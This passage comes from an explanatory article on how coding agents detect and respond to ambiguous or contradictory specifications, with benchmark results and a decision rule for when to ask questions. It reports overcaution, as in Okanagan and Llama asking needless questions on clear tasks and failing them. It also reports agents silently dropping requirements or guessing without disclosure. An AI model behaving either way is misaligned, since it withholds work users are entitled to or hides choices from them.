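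Some of these errors may be in the labels. The "ambiguous" version of a problem about swapping upper and lower case asks that letters which "normally stand tall now crouch", and the reverse. The wording is odd but has only one plausible reading, so under the filter a model that calls it clear is right. Some of the "clear" originals are also unclear. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, cite an MBPP problem that asks for the largest value in a list of mixed types, where the tests expect the largest integer. Nobody could guess that from the description. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) uses labels that are easier to check. Its 419 problems are ambiguous only because information was deleted, and each deletion comes with a question and answer that would restore what is missing.

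*Clarity Is Not Assumed* introduced a larger benchmark, Orchid, in October 2026. Orchid has 1,304 tasks, each with four ambiguous versions. In one version, the word "it" in "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" could mean the sorted list or the original. A language model wrote all 5,216 versions, and people spent more than 246 hours checking 1,312 of them. The models tested on Orchid are older than the benchmark, dating from 2023 to January 2025.

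Most of those models flagged most of the ambiguous versions, but they also flagged most of the clear ones. Their precision, the share of flags that were correct, stayed around 50%. Flagging every version would give the same precision, because the test pairs each ambiguous version with a clear one. On one subset, Claude 3.5 flagged all 164 descriptions with a semantic ambiguity and, judging by its precision, about 162 of the 164 clear originals. An agent that asked a question whenever it flagged a description this way would ask one on nearly every task.

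Models also differ widely in how many descriptions they judge ambiguous. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) had three models find and rewrite the ambiguous descriptions in a 378-problem version of MBPP. Qwen2.5 rewrote 37% of all the descriptions, DeepSeek-V3 44% and GPT-4o 83%.

Newer models do better, at least on contradictions. Biyani and Dvijotham used a GPT-5.6 Sol judge as a baseline, and its detection and false-alarm rates give a coefficient of about 0.62. That judge could read the codebase and only had to look for conflicts, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Larbi and colleagues' scores.

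A dedicated classifier costs less to run than a large model. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) trained a small language model to rate the clarity of coding requests on a four-point scale. GPT-4o-mini generated the 4,161 training examples, so the classifier's ratings probably reflect that model's standard of clarity. The scale also doesn't separate ambiguous requests from contradictory ones.

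### The coding errors that each defect causes

Larbi and colleagues also had the models write code from the flawed descriptions and ran the original tests on it. GPT-4's results on HumanEval, in percent:

| Description | Passed all tests | Ran but failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8 | 24.4 |
| Incomplete | 45.1 | 53.7 |
| Ambiguous | 34.8 | 64.6 |
| Contradictory | 6.7 | 89.0 |

The tests still require what the original author wanted, so a program that follows the other side of a contradiction will fail. The second column, which matters more for detection, shows that nearly all the failing programs ran without crashing, so an agent that waits for an error message will rarely notice a flawed description.

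When programs crashed, the kind of error was a poor indicator of the defect in the description. Larbi and colleagues associate incomplete descriptions with structural errors, and these descriptions accounted for 41% of the syntax errors and 52% of the indentation errors. They associate ambiguous descriptions with wrong assumptions about the data, such as looking up a key that doesn't exist, but only 18 such errors occurred in total. They associate contradictory descriptions with undefined names and invalid values, but the original descriptions produced more of both than the contradictory ones did. Type errors made up 83% of the 3,114 errors, and about three quarters or more of the crashes under every kind of description.

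### Sampling programs and comparing their outputs

The second method relies on the model's behaviour instead of its opinion. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, assumed that a clear description leads a model to write programs that behave alike, even if the code differs, and that an unclear description leads to programs that behave differently. Their check works as follows:

1. A model writes some test inputs, including awkward ones. A script produces more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
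2. The model writes n programs from the same description, with some randomness so that the programs can differ.
3. The checker runs every program on every input.
4. It groups the programs that gave identical outputs on all inputs.
5. If there is only one group, it treats the description as clear. If there are several, a model compares one program from each group and writes questions about the differences.

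ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 MBPP problems as unclear. After ten people answered its questions, the share of all 427 problems that GPT-4 solved on the first attempt rose from 71% to 81%. The ten people could see the problems' tests while answering, so their answers may have been more precise than a typical requester's.

SpecFix, the tool that Jia and colleagues built, replaces the yes-or-no result with a measure of how widely the programs spread. If pᵢ is the share of programs in group i, the semantic entropy is

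H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is 0 when all programs are in one group and grows as they spread over more groups. ClarifyGPT in effect flags every description with H > 0.

For the rounding shop, suppose a model writes 20 programs from the line "round the price to the nearest whole number" and the test f(2.5)==3. The counts here are made up:

| Group | Programs | f(2.4) | f(2.5) | f(−2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
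| Halves go up | 12 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Halves go away from zero | 6 | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| Halves go to the nearest even number | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

With logarithms to base 2, H is about 1.30. But the last group fails the requester's test, so those two programs are wrong. Without them, H is about 0.92. The two remaining groups differ only at −2.5, so the useful question is whether a refund of 2.50 should be rounded to 2 or 3. If the inputs had not included a negative number ending in .5, the 18 programs would have formed one group and the description would have looked clear.

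The size of a group reflects what the model tends to write, so it is weak evidence of what the requester wants. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the description is "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs did both steps in order, as the worked example required. The other 90% swapped the case of only the consonants.

Programs can also disagree because some contain bugs. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* measured how often two programs from the same model passed different tests. For GPT-4, this happened in 14% of pairs on the clear HumanEval descriptions and 28% on the ambiguous versions. For the weaker CodeLlama on a harder set of tasks, the figures were 50% and 48%. So when a model can barely do the task, disagreement between its programs is not evidence of ambiguity. Removing the programs that fail the stated tests, as in the rounding example, eliminates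 some of the disagreement caused by bugs.

### When every sample makes the same guess

ClarifyGPT's assumption that an unclear specification will produce programs that behave differently often fails. Suppose the shop gives no test and all 20 programs call Python's built-in `round`. They all return 2 for 2.5, so the checker finds one group and triggers no clarifying question, and a requester who wanted 3 gets the wrong program.

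Richter and Papadakis call it detrimental semantic collapse when all the sampled programs behave alike and are wrong. They measured it by sampling ten programs per task from each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They compared the programs on the benchmarks' own test inputs, so badly chosen inputs can't explain the result.

| Benchmark | Collapse onto a wrong program, original descriptions | Change with planted defects |
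|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | about 3% of tasks or slightly more | 1.07 to 3.67 times as often |
| MBPP | 10% to 16% | 1.45 to 5.53 times as often, reaching 23% to 55% |
| LiveCodeBench | 18% to 32% | 0.92 to 1.00 times as often |

LiveCodeBench consists of difficult programming-contest problems, so many of the models' shared mistakes there probably come from failing to solve the problem. Its descriptions also contain worked examples, which partly make up for the information the planted defect removed. On MBPP, an answer counts as wrong if it differs from the original author's program, so some models may have chosen a reading that the altered text allows, though they should still have asked a clarifying question.

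Sampling detects some defects in specifications. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, planted defects made disagreement among the sampled programs 2.79 times as common on average. But for 50% to 73% of the ambiguous and incomplete MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the defect, all ten programs still fell into a single group.

Drawing more samples reduces the risk of missing a reading only slowly. If the model writes a program with different behaviour with probability ε, the chance that n samples all miss it is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten samples and ε = 0.26, that chance is about 5%, so ten programs can match even when there is another reading that the model would choose a quarter of the time. Keeping the chance at about 5% when ε = 0.01 takes about 300 samples. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 378 MBPP tasks, Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would raise the cost from $13 to more than $391. Going from 10 to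 25 samples reduced GPT-4.1-mini's rate of wrong collapse on the original MBPP tasks only from 11.1% to 8.5%. Raising the randomness setting from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced it from 15.1% to 11.1% at no extra cost.

Drawing more samples won't reveal a reading that the model never chooses. One way to look for such a reading is to add a translator and tell it to adopt the reading that none of the others chose, as Shashank did.

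Even when the programs disagree, the resulting question may miss the main ambiguity. Two programs can share a wrong reading and differ only on an empty list, and the model will then ask about empty lists. Richter and Papadakis tested such conversations with GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, using a simulated user who knew the intended program. The questions raised the pass rate from 36% to 51%, but it was 76% with the original descriptions.

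### What samples show on a contradictory task

Suppose the shop's tests require both f(2.5)==3 and f(2.5)==2. If 11 programs return 3 and 9 return 2, the checker finds two groups and the task looks ambiguous. If all 20 return 3, it finds one group and the task looks clear.

On the contradictory versions of MBPP, each model's ten programs agreed on 57% to 65% of the tasks, depending on the model, and disagreed on the rest. Three newer models also agreed with each other on nine of Shashank's ten planted conflicts.

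Whether a model's samples split between conflicting requirements or all drop the same one depends partly on how the requirements are written. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 550 mathematical tasks, each with two descriptions that defined different functions and an input on which the functions differed. The model's answer showed which description it had followed. When a formal description conflicted with one in plain language, the models followed the formal one in 87% of the answers that matched either side. They followed plain language over worked examples in 78%. But GPT-5.4-nano followed the examples over plain language in 56% of its answers, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in only 3%. A model with a preference as strong as Llama's will probably drop the same requirement in every sample. A rate near 50% doesn't guarantee a split on any one task,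 because these rates are averages over many tasks.

Running a program from each group against every stated requirement also separates these cases. This is automatic for tests and worked examples, but someone must first turn a prose rule into a test, such as "the charge for 4,999 cents is at most the charge for 5,000 cents" in the checkout task.

| Groups | Result of the check | Likely explanation |
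|---|---|---|
| Several | Two or more groups meet every requirement | An underspecified task |
| Several | Only one group meets every requirement | Bugs or misreadings in the other groups |
| Several | Every group breaks a requirement | A contradiction, or a task too hard for the model |
| One | It meets every requirement | A clear task, or a guess that all samples share |
| One | It breaks a requirement | A contradiction, or a misreading that all samples share |

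SpecFix does part of this check. For each group, it computes the fraction of the description's worked examples that the programs get right, which Jia and colleagues call example consistency. In an ablation with GPT-4o on HumanEval, revising descriptions using only this measure raised the pass rate by 4.2%, compared with 0.9% using only semantic entropy and 6.8% using both.

One of their cases shows that a specification isn't necessarily contradictory when programs fail one of its requirements. The task, as described, is to remove "repeating" connections from a graph. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept the first copy of each repeated connection and deleted the others, so they formed one group. All 20 failed the worked example, in which every copy is deleted. The task is possible, because a program that deletes every copy satisfies both the text and the example.

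SpecFix's next step helps tell a shared misreading from a contradiction. A model tries to repair one of the failing programs until it passes. If the repaired program meets every requirement, the task is possible. If the attempts keep failing, the task may be contradictory or just too hard, so an infeasibility report needs a specific conflict as evidence. In the shop example with two incompatible tests, changing the result for 2.5 from 3 to 2 fixes one test and breaks the other, so those two tests are the conflict to report.

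## Choosing between a question, a stated assumption and an infeasibility report

An agent's best response to an open decision or a conflict depends on more than the defect. If a specification doesn't say whether to round a refund of 2.50 to 2 or 3, it may be worth asking the shop's owner while they are at the keyboard. If the agent is working overnight, a stated assumption is probably better.

### Four questions in order

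The agent can work through four questions, starting with the ones it can answer without the requester:

1. Can the repository, its documentation or earlier sessions settle the point? If so, the agent follows what it finds and mentions where it found it.
2. If requirements conflict, does one source outrank the other? If so, the agent follows the higher-ranked source and names the requirement that it leaves unmet.
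3. If the conflict remains or a prerequisite is missing, can the requester change a requirement or supply what is missing? If not, the agent writes an infeasibility report.
4. Is anyone there to answer? If so, a question may be worth its cost. If not, the agent states an assumption or writes a report.

Searching the repository comes first because it takes none of the requester's time. The shop's invoice code may already round −2.50 to −3, or the exchange-rate file that seems to be missing may have moved to another folder.

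Earlier sessions can help when the same person repeatedly leaves the same kind of thing unspecified. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) tests this with a benchmark of 600 coding sessions covering 60 combinations of user and ambiguity. It gives twelve models new requests with and without the user's history, and scores both whether the program works and how many turns it took. But history is weaker evidence than code because preferences change. Under OpenAI's current guidance, as described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user calls it one, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If the shop's owner once asked for halves to be rounded to the nearest even number in a tax summary, that is only a hint about how to round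 refunds.

For the second question, an agent needs a ranking that somebody has set. OpenAI publishes one in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's own rules come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same rank. Text that the model reads through a tool, such as the contents of a file, has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. The instruction "Make the tests pass" would presumably give the tests such authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the Spec of October 2026 with an older version and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

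In coding tasks this ranking often fails to resolve the conflict, because both requirements come from the same requester in the same message. An explicit rule such as "the description comes first", which Zhong and colleagues gave their agents, does resolve it. A model's habit of favouring formal text over plain language, which Wang and colleagues measured, is not a ranking, because nobody chose it. Even "the later instruction wins" can mislead when the later message contains a mistake. OpenAI gives the example of a user who forgets a "not", and tells its models to lean towards asking for confirmation before any action with serious consequences.

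The third question is what the requester can change. The store can rewrite its own shipping rule, but not a tax law or the file format that its bank accepts. The requester may or may not be able to supply a missing prerequisite. The owner may be able to grant access to the exchange-rate file in a minute. But in an example from *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), somebody asks an agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Nobody can supply the other six, although the requester might accept five.

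The answers can change during the work, so the agent has to return to these questions when it learns something new. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for what users should be able to expect of agents, puts this ability in its top tier for handling unclear requests. In its coding example, an agent finds a deprecated library halfway through a task, pauses and asks which alternative to use.

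| State of the task | Somebody can answer | Nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Write the program | Write the program |
| Underspecified | Ask if the question pays, otherwise state an assumption | State an assumption, but leave out any step that would do serious, permanent harm if the assumption is wrong |
| Contradictory but open to change | Name the conflict and ask which requirement should give way | Write an infeasibility report that lists the changes that would make the task possible |
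| Impossible with all requirements fixed | Write an infeasibility report | Write an infeasibility report |

If a task lacks a prerequisite that the requester could supply, it belongs in the third row, except that the response is a request for the missing item instead of a question about the conflict.

### When a question pays

Suppose an underspecified task has got as far as the fourth question and the agent has a best reading. Four quantities decide whether it should ask:

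- p is the chance that the best reading is wrong.
- L is the loss if it is wrong.
- q is the chance that a question brings a useful answer, meaning one that settles the point.
- c is the cost of asking, including the interruption and the wait.

If the agent doesn't ask, its expected loss is pL. If it asks, it pays c for certain, and with probability 1 − q it gets no useful answer and falls back on the same reading. Its expected loss is then c + (1 − q)pL. Asking is better when

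c + (1 − q)pL < pL, which simplifies to q × p × L > c.

If the penalty for asking is 1, q = 0.8, p = 0.3 and L = 10, the left side is 2.4, so the agent should ask. If p, the chance of error, is 0.1 instead, the left side is 0.8, so the agent should go ahead with its best reading. The break-even point is p = 0.125.

A stated assumption changes L, because a requester who knows about the choice can catch a mistake early. If that cuts the loss from 10 to 3, the left side is only 0.72 even at p = 0.3, so the agent should state its assumption and carry on. The break-even point rises to about p = 0.42. The expected losses for these numbers are:

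| Response | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Question, then a silent guess if no useful answer comes | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Question, then a stated assumption if no useful answer comes | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Stated assumption | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The figure of 3 depends on the requester reading the stated assumption. Suppose the loss is 1 for a correction right after delivery and 10 for a mistake that reaches customers. The average loss from a wrong assumption is then 3 only if the requester catches seven out of nine. If the agent puts the assumption in a long summary that nobody opens, the average rises back towards 10 and asking a question becomes worthwhile again.

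The rule comes from a standard quantity in decision analysis, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). This is the amount by which a decision-maker's average result would improve if they learned the truth before choosing. Let P(r) be the probability that the requester means reading r, and let ℓ(a, r) be the loss from delivering program a when they mean r. Then

EVPI = minₐ Σᵣ P(r) ℓ(a, r) − Σᵣ P(r) minₐ ℓ(a, r)

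The first term is the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve by committing to one program now. The second is its expected loss if it first learns the intended reading and then writes the best program for it. If the right program always has a loss of 0 and any wrong one has a loss of L, the first term is pL and the second is 0, so the EVPI is pL. Multiplying by q allows for a requester who doesn't reply or doesn't know. (This treats q as the same for every reading, but people may be less able to answer when they want something unusual.) No answer can reduce expected loss by more than perfect information would, so a question that adds more loss than the EVPI is never worth asking, however well the agent words it.

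The full formula also covers mistakes of unequal severity, where the best reading to act on may not be the most likely one. Suppose "clean up the old orders" means deletion with probability 0.7 and archiving with probability 0.3. Deleting orders that the requester wanted to keep is a loss of 10, and archiving orders that they wanted gone is a loss of 1. The expected loss is 3 for deletion and 0.7 for archiving, so the agent should archive. The EVPI is also 0.7, so the agent shouldn't ask if asking has a loss of 1.

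Estimating p is the hard part. An agent could use the share of its sampled programs that follow each reading. In the earlier rounding example, 6 of the 18 programs that passed the test rounded halves away from zero, which suggests p = 1/3 for rounding halves up. But this method gives p = 0 whenever all the samples make the same guess, so the agent should also search deliberately for a second reading.

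The other quantities aren't fixed either. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically, so each needless question could lower q for the questions that matter. Asking several questions in one message interrupts the user only once. If the penalty for an interruption is 1, two questions worth 0.8 each aren't worth asking separately, but they are worth asking together because their combined value is 1.6.

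When nobody is there to answer, q is 0 and asking isn't worthwhile, however high the stakes. An assumption may still be unsafe, so the agent has to compare the expected loss from acting with the loss from leaving the step undone until somebody can look. The shop can reverse a wrong rounding rule on an unmerged branch in seconds, but it can't easily reverse a night's worth of refunds.

### Three ways to treat a contradiction

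Researchers disagree about where contradictions belong, and the disagreement has practical consequences because a benchmark's classes usually determine which response it rewards.

Wu and Fard treat a contradiction as one more reason to ask a question. That is right whenever one of the requirements is a mistake, because the requester can identify it and a single answer makes the task possible. This approach suits their problems, which always have a correct answer because they created each defect by altering a sound problem. But real requesters may want both requirements. The store probably does want free shipping at $50 and a charge that never falls, and it can't have both. The agent first has to explain that the two rules conflict, so "Which did you mean?" is a poor question there.

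Chen and colleagues, at Salesforce, sort blocked tasks into three classes. Infeasible tasks lack a prerequisite or require an unsupported operation. Ambiguous tasks have conflicting or incomplete requirements. In a trap, the input looks usable but contains a blocker that appears only during execution, such as an order that belongs to someone else. In all three cases, the required response is to abandon the task and identify the blocker.

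Grouping conflict with underspecification is reasonable because both defects are in the text and both need a decision from the requester, whereas a missing file has to be supplied. The separate class for traps is useful because an agent that starts work on a trap has done nothing wrong until it meets the blocker. But for a coding agent, the ambiguous class mixes two situations that need different responses. The agent can still deliver a working program with a stated assumption if the text doesn't say how to round 2.5, but not if two tests require different values for it. Abandoning both makes more sense in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where the altered requirement is always a consequential one and the agent can only commit or defer. A coding agent trained on that rule could learn to hand back every task with an open rounding question.

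*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) covers searches that return nothing. A user wants a car with a certain make, style, transmission and drive, plus two or four further wishes such as a maximum price or a minimum fuel economy, and the catalogue has no such car. Kurmaz treats the problem as choosing which wish to relax, and the right one is whichever matters least to the user. Each of the 122 queries comes with a short persona that hints at the user's priorities and with hidden weights that determine the correct answer.

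Kurmaz tried three ways of inferring those priorities from the conversation: scoring each wish as it comes up, scoring all of them at the end, and comparing them in pairs. Scoring at the end was the most accurate, relaxing the right wish 56% of the time. The models had only 8 or 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may well do better.

This view takes into account that a contradiction can usually be resolved, often in several ways. In 81 of the queries, dropping any one of the further wishes produces a match. The shop's conflict between the accountant's rule and the two tests has the same structure, because dropping any one of the three makes a working function possible. A solver can find such a conflict, but it cannot determine which requirement the requester values least. Kurmaz makes the same criticism of a solver-based baseline.

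The analogy fails when the agent acts on its inference. A car buyer sees at once that the suggested car costs more than they wanted to pay, and can refuse it. A program that has dropped a requirement, like those in Shashank's study, looks like any other program until somebody hits the case that the requirement covered. At 56% accuracy, an agent that chose for the requester would discard the wrong requirement almost half the time. In a passage of its current Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its models not to treat a prediction about what a user would decide as the user's decision. An estimate of the requester's priorities is better used to order the options in a question or a report.

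These views are compatible if the agent classifies the defect first and then chooses a response. The agent can tell whether a specification is contradictory from the specification alone, but the choice between asking and reporting also depends on whether the requester is available and can change a requirement. D'Oro and colleagues include both responses in one framework. In the lower tiers, the agent refuses impossible tasks. In the top tier, an agent that finds an airline's website down asks which other airline the user would prefer.

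When an agent finds a contradiction and has nobody to ask, it can't just state an assumption about which requirement to relax. A stated assumption picks one reading of the specification to implement, and no reading of a contradictory specification can be satisfied. If the agent relaxed a requirement, it would be writing a program for a different specification. That program can still be useful if the agent labels it as an option and delivers it with the infeasibility report, without presenting the task as complete.

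### Writing an assumption or a report that the requester can use

"I assumed standard rounding" is not a usable assumption, because the standard differs between JavaScript and Python. A usable version names the open point, shows an input on which the readings differ, gives the reason for the choice, and says where to change it:

> I found no rule in the description or the repository for rounding a refund that ends in .50. I round halves away from zero so that a refund cancels its purchase. This turns −2.50 into −3, whereas rounding halves up would give −2. You can change this in `round_price` in `prices.py`.

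The sentence about the repository shows the owner that the agent made the choice itself. According to KIberblick, OpenAI's current Spec similarly requires models to keep what the user told them separate from what they inferred. It also matters when the agent states an assumption. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to book a business trip. The model lists its plan, including an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and waits for corrections before it books anything.

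An infeasibility report has to let the requester check the verdict without repeating the agent's work. For the checkout task it could read:

> I can't complete `checkout` as written. Shipping costs $4.99 for carts under $50 and is free at $50 or more, so a $49.99 cart comes to $54.98 and a $50.00 cart to $50.00. Another rule forbids the total charge from falling when a customer adds items. I could complete it if the total may drop at $50, or if the shipping fee shrinks as the cart approaches $50. Which would you prefer? I haven't written the function or changed any tests.

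The infeasibility report names only the rules that clash and gives two calls that prove the conflict. It then offers ways to resolve the conflict and describes the state of the code, so the owner knows whether the repository contains a partly written function. If a prerequisite is missing, the report lists the places where the agent looked as proof and names what the requester would have to supply. Ending with a question does no harm when nobody is available to answer, since the next person to read the report can answer it.

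An infeasibility report also has to give the right reason. Chen and colleagues give full credit only when the agent itself abandons the task and names the correct blocker. Agents met this standard much less often than they recognized the blocker. A vague report such as "the requirements conflict" could be right by luck. An agent that has made failed attempts but can't name a blocker should report the attempts.

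### Developers' published guidance

OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024) included a setting called "interactive", on by default, that told the model to write in a chatty style and ask clarifying questions. The model was to drop the chatty style when the setting was off.

By October 2025, OpenAI wanted the model to judge from the situation how to handle unclear intent. The model was to give a robust answer or a safe guess, with stated assumptions and questions "as appropriate", and to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what a reasonable person would. For longer autonomous work, OpenAI asked for an agreed scope covering which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. Where goals remained unclear, the model was to minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. The product could also set the scope. In the coding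 example, a user who has turned on automatic edits asks for a fix to a memory leak, and the model makes the fix and explains it without asking anything.

OpenAI updated the Spec again on 29 October 2026 because, according to its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. According to KIberblick, a model that faces something unclear, sensitive or expensive should now disclose its assumption or ask. The Spec's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. The value-of-a-question rule also favors asking in this case, since new bank details raise both the chance of a mistake and the loss from one.

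Mowshowitz says the new advice on ambiguous requests is to address every interpretation where possible, and otherwise to seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. A chat reply can cover two interpretations in two paragraphs, but a function can't return both −2 and −3. The agent can, however, make the rounding rule a parameter and state the default. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bill-payment example seems open to that criticism, because hardly anyone would want the agent to pay without checking.

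Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the top rank, which nobody can override, to the user-level defaults, so a user can explicitly tell an overnight agent to worry less about them. He also reports that a top-rank rule now requires models to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation, an evaluation or a training run. Under that rule, an agent in training should hesitate over an irreversible step just as it would in a customer's repository.

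Meta's researchers favor asking more often. One of D'Oro and colleagues' principles is that an agent should clarify and confirm "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". Taken literally, this assumes that asking has no downside, so the agent would ask about refunds even at a 1% chance of error. Another principle softens this by having the agent learn a user's preferences so that it needs to interrupt less. Neither company publishes a threshold for p or L, so someone who trains a coding agent has to choose one. KIberblick also quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

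## How coding agents respond to ambiguous and impossible tasks

Coding agents mostly write the program without asking for clarification unless they are prompted to ask. *ClarEval* (2026) gives an example in which three models receive the same vague request to "organize" a list. The first asks whether that means sorting, and in which direction. The second asks about the structure of the items and doesn't ask about sorting order until its third turn. The third writes code that sorts by ID in ascending order, without mentioning that the request could have meant something else.

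How often each of these happens depends on the model, the instructions and the software around the model. It also depends on the benchmark, because each benchmark includes only some of the states a task can be in.

### Early models and the three defects

On HumanEvalComm, published in 2024, Wu and Fard let models either write code or ask questions, and counted every first reply without code as a question. The question rates, in percent:

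| Model | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 5.8 |
| CodeLlama | 13.6 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 5.8 | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 26.0 | 48.7 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 39.6 | 37.7 | 28.1 |
| Okanagan, an agent built on GPT-3.5 | 65.6 | 93.2 | 55.2 |

In four of the six rows, contradictions have the lowest rate or tie for it. Wu and Fard suggest that noticing a conflict takes more reasoning than noticing a gap. Staying silent also did less harm when the problem was contradictory. GPT-3.5 solved 53% of the contradictory problems, compared with 34% of the ambiguous and 28% of the incomplete ones, probably because the contradictory versions mostly kept the correct description and changed only the worked examples.

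The rates are rough because a reply without code isn't always a question. DeepSeek Chat often left out code formatting even on clear problems, so its rates are probably too high.

Okanagan writes a program, looks for questions to ask about it, and rewrites it using the answers. It asked far more often than plain GPT-3.5, but it also asked about clear problems. Wu and Fard graded the first reply to clear problems, so a needless question counted as a failure, and the share of these problems solved fell from 66% to 27%.

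### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether agents can tell a clear task from an underspecified one. GPT-4o shortened each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing most of the technical detail. An agent received either the full issue or the short one, and none of the tasks was impossible.

The instructions had three versions, which differed in how strongly they encouraged questions. The neutral version said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check that it had everything it needed, and the strong one said that asking questions was critical to success. Each cell below gives the percentage of clear issues on which the agent asked a question, then the percentage of underspecified issues on which it did not.

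| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 / 44 | 10 / 42 | 3 / 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 / 81 | 24 / 9 | 36 / 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0 / 97 | 2 / 90 | 6 / 66 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30 / 31 | 8 / 83 | 4 / 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 / 57 | 95 / 9 | 93 / 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama asked nearly every time when the prompt strongly encouraged it. Both made the right choice about half the time, which is no better than random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model for which strong encouragement reduced both kinds of error. For most of the others, the prompt only changed how often they asked, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less often the more the prompt encouraged asking.

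Real tasks may be harder to sort than these shortened issues. The shortened issues had lost their code snippets and error messages, so an agent could recognize many of them by style alone. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally underspecified issues had more concrete technical detail.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions, also affects how often an agent asks questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two harnesses on tasks from *ClarifyCodeBench*. The agent asked at least one question on 5% of 80 clear tasks in Claude Code and on 32.5% in OpenHands, over six times as many. On the underspecified tasks, its questions covered only slightly more of the missing details in OpenHands (8.4%) than in Claude Code (6.3%).

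### Asking about the right thing

An agent can notice that a task is underspecified and still ask about the wrong detail. *ClarifyCodeBench* can measure this because it records which sentences were deleted from each task. Of its 419 underspecified tasks, 199 lack one detail, 169 lack two and 51 lack three, so an ideal agent would ask 1.65 questions per task on average. No task is contradictory. At each turn the model either asks one question or writes the program. If it asks about anything other than a deleted detail, it is told that nothing is ambiguous there.

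Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per task, GPT-5 asked 0.70, DeepSeek-V3.2 asked 1.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to the ideal number, but on tasks missing one detail it asked about that detail only 30% of the time, and no other model did better. On tasks missing two details, the best model asked about both in 8% of cases.

With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved slightly more of the complete tasks (50.0%, up from 48.8%), but it asked even fewer questions and solved fewer of the underspecified tasks (34.3%, down from 38.2%).

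How often models asked about a missing detail depended heavily on the kind of detail. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning always asked about missing numerical precision, which includes rounding. No model asked about a missing comparison rule, such as how to break ties, more than 12.5% of the time. That figure is one in eight, so these categories are probably small and the exact percentages rough.

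The benchmark's main score for questions has a blind spot. Let K be the number of missing details, n the number of questions asked, and hᵢ equal 1 if question i hits a detail that no earlier question has covered and 0 otherwise. The score is

TKQR = [Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σᵢ₌₁^min(n,K) 1 / log₂(i + 1)]

The turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR) rewards agents for asking important questions early. Suppose a task lacks two details. An agent that asks one useless question and then one good one scores 0.63 / 1.63, or about 0.39. An agent that asks one good question and stops gets a perfect 1 / 1, even though it still has to guess the other detail. The benchmark penalizes stopping early in a separate score for the number of rounds. The share of missing details that the agent asked about is easier to interpret than TKQR.

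Fang and colleagues report that share for newer models, which they ran at low reasoning effort. In percent:

| Model | Missing details it asked about | Questions that hit a missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.1 | 59.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.8 | 44.7 |

When GPT-5.5 asked, it was usually right to ask, but it left 85% of the missing details to a guess.

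Fang and colleagues' CONTRA method first drafts many candidate questions. It then writes three programs for each of two possible answers to a question, and keeps the question only if the two groups of programs produce different majority outputs on some input. This raised the share of missing details that GPT-5.5 found from 15% to 37%, but the share of tasks it then solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%.

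One possible reason is that GPT-5.5 already guessed many of the details correctly. The tasks come from public programming contests, and *ClarifyCodeBench* warns that models may have seen the full versions in training. A requester with a private codebase can't rely on the model to guess correctly, so the pass rates may understate how useful the extra questions are.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

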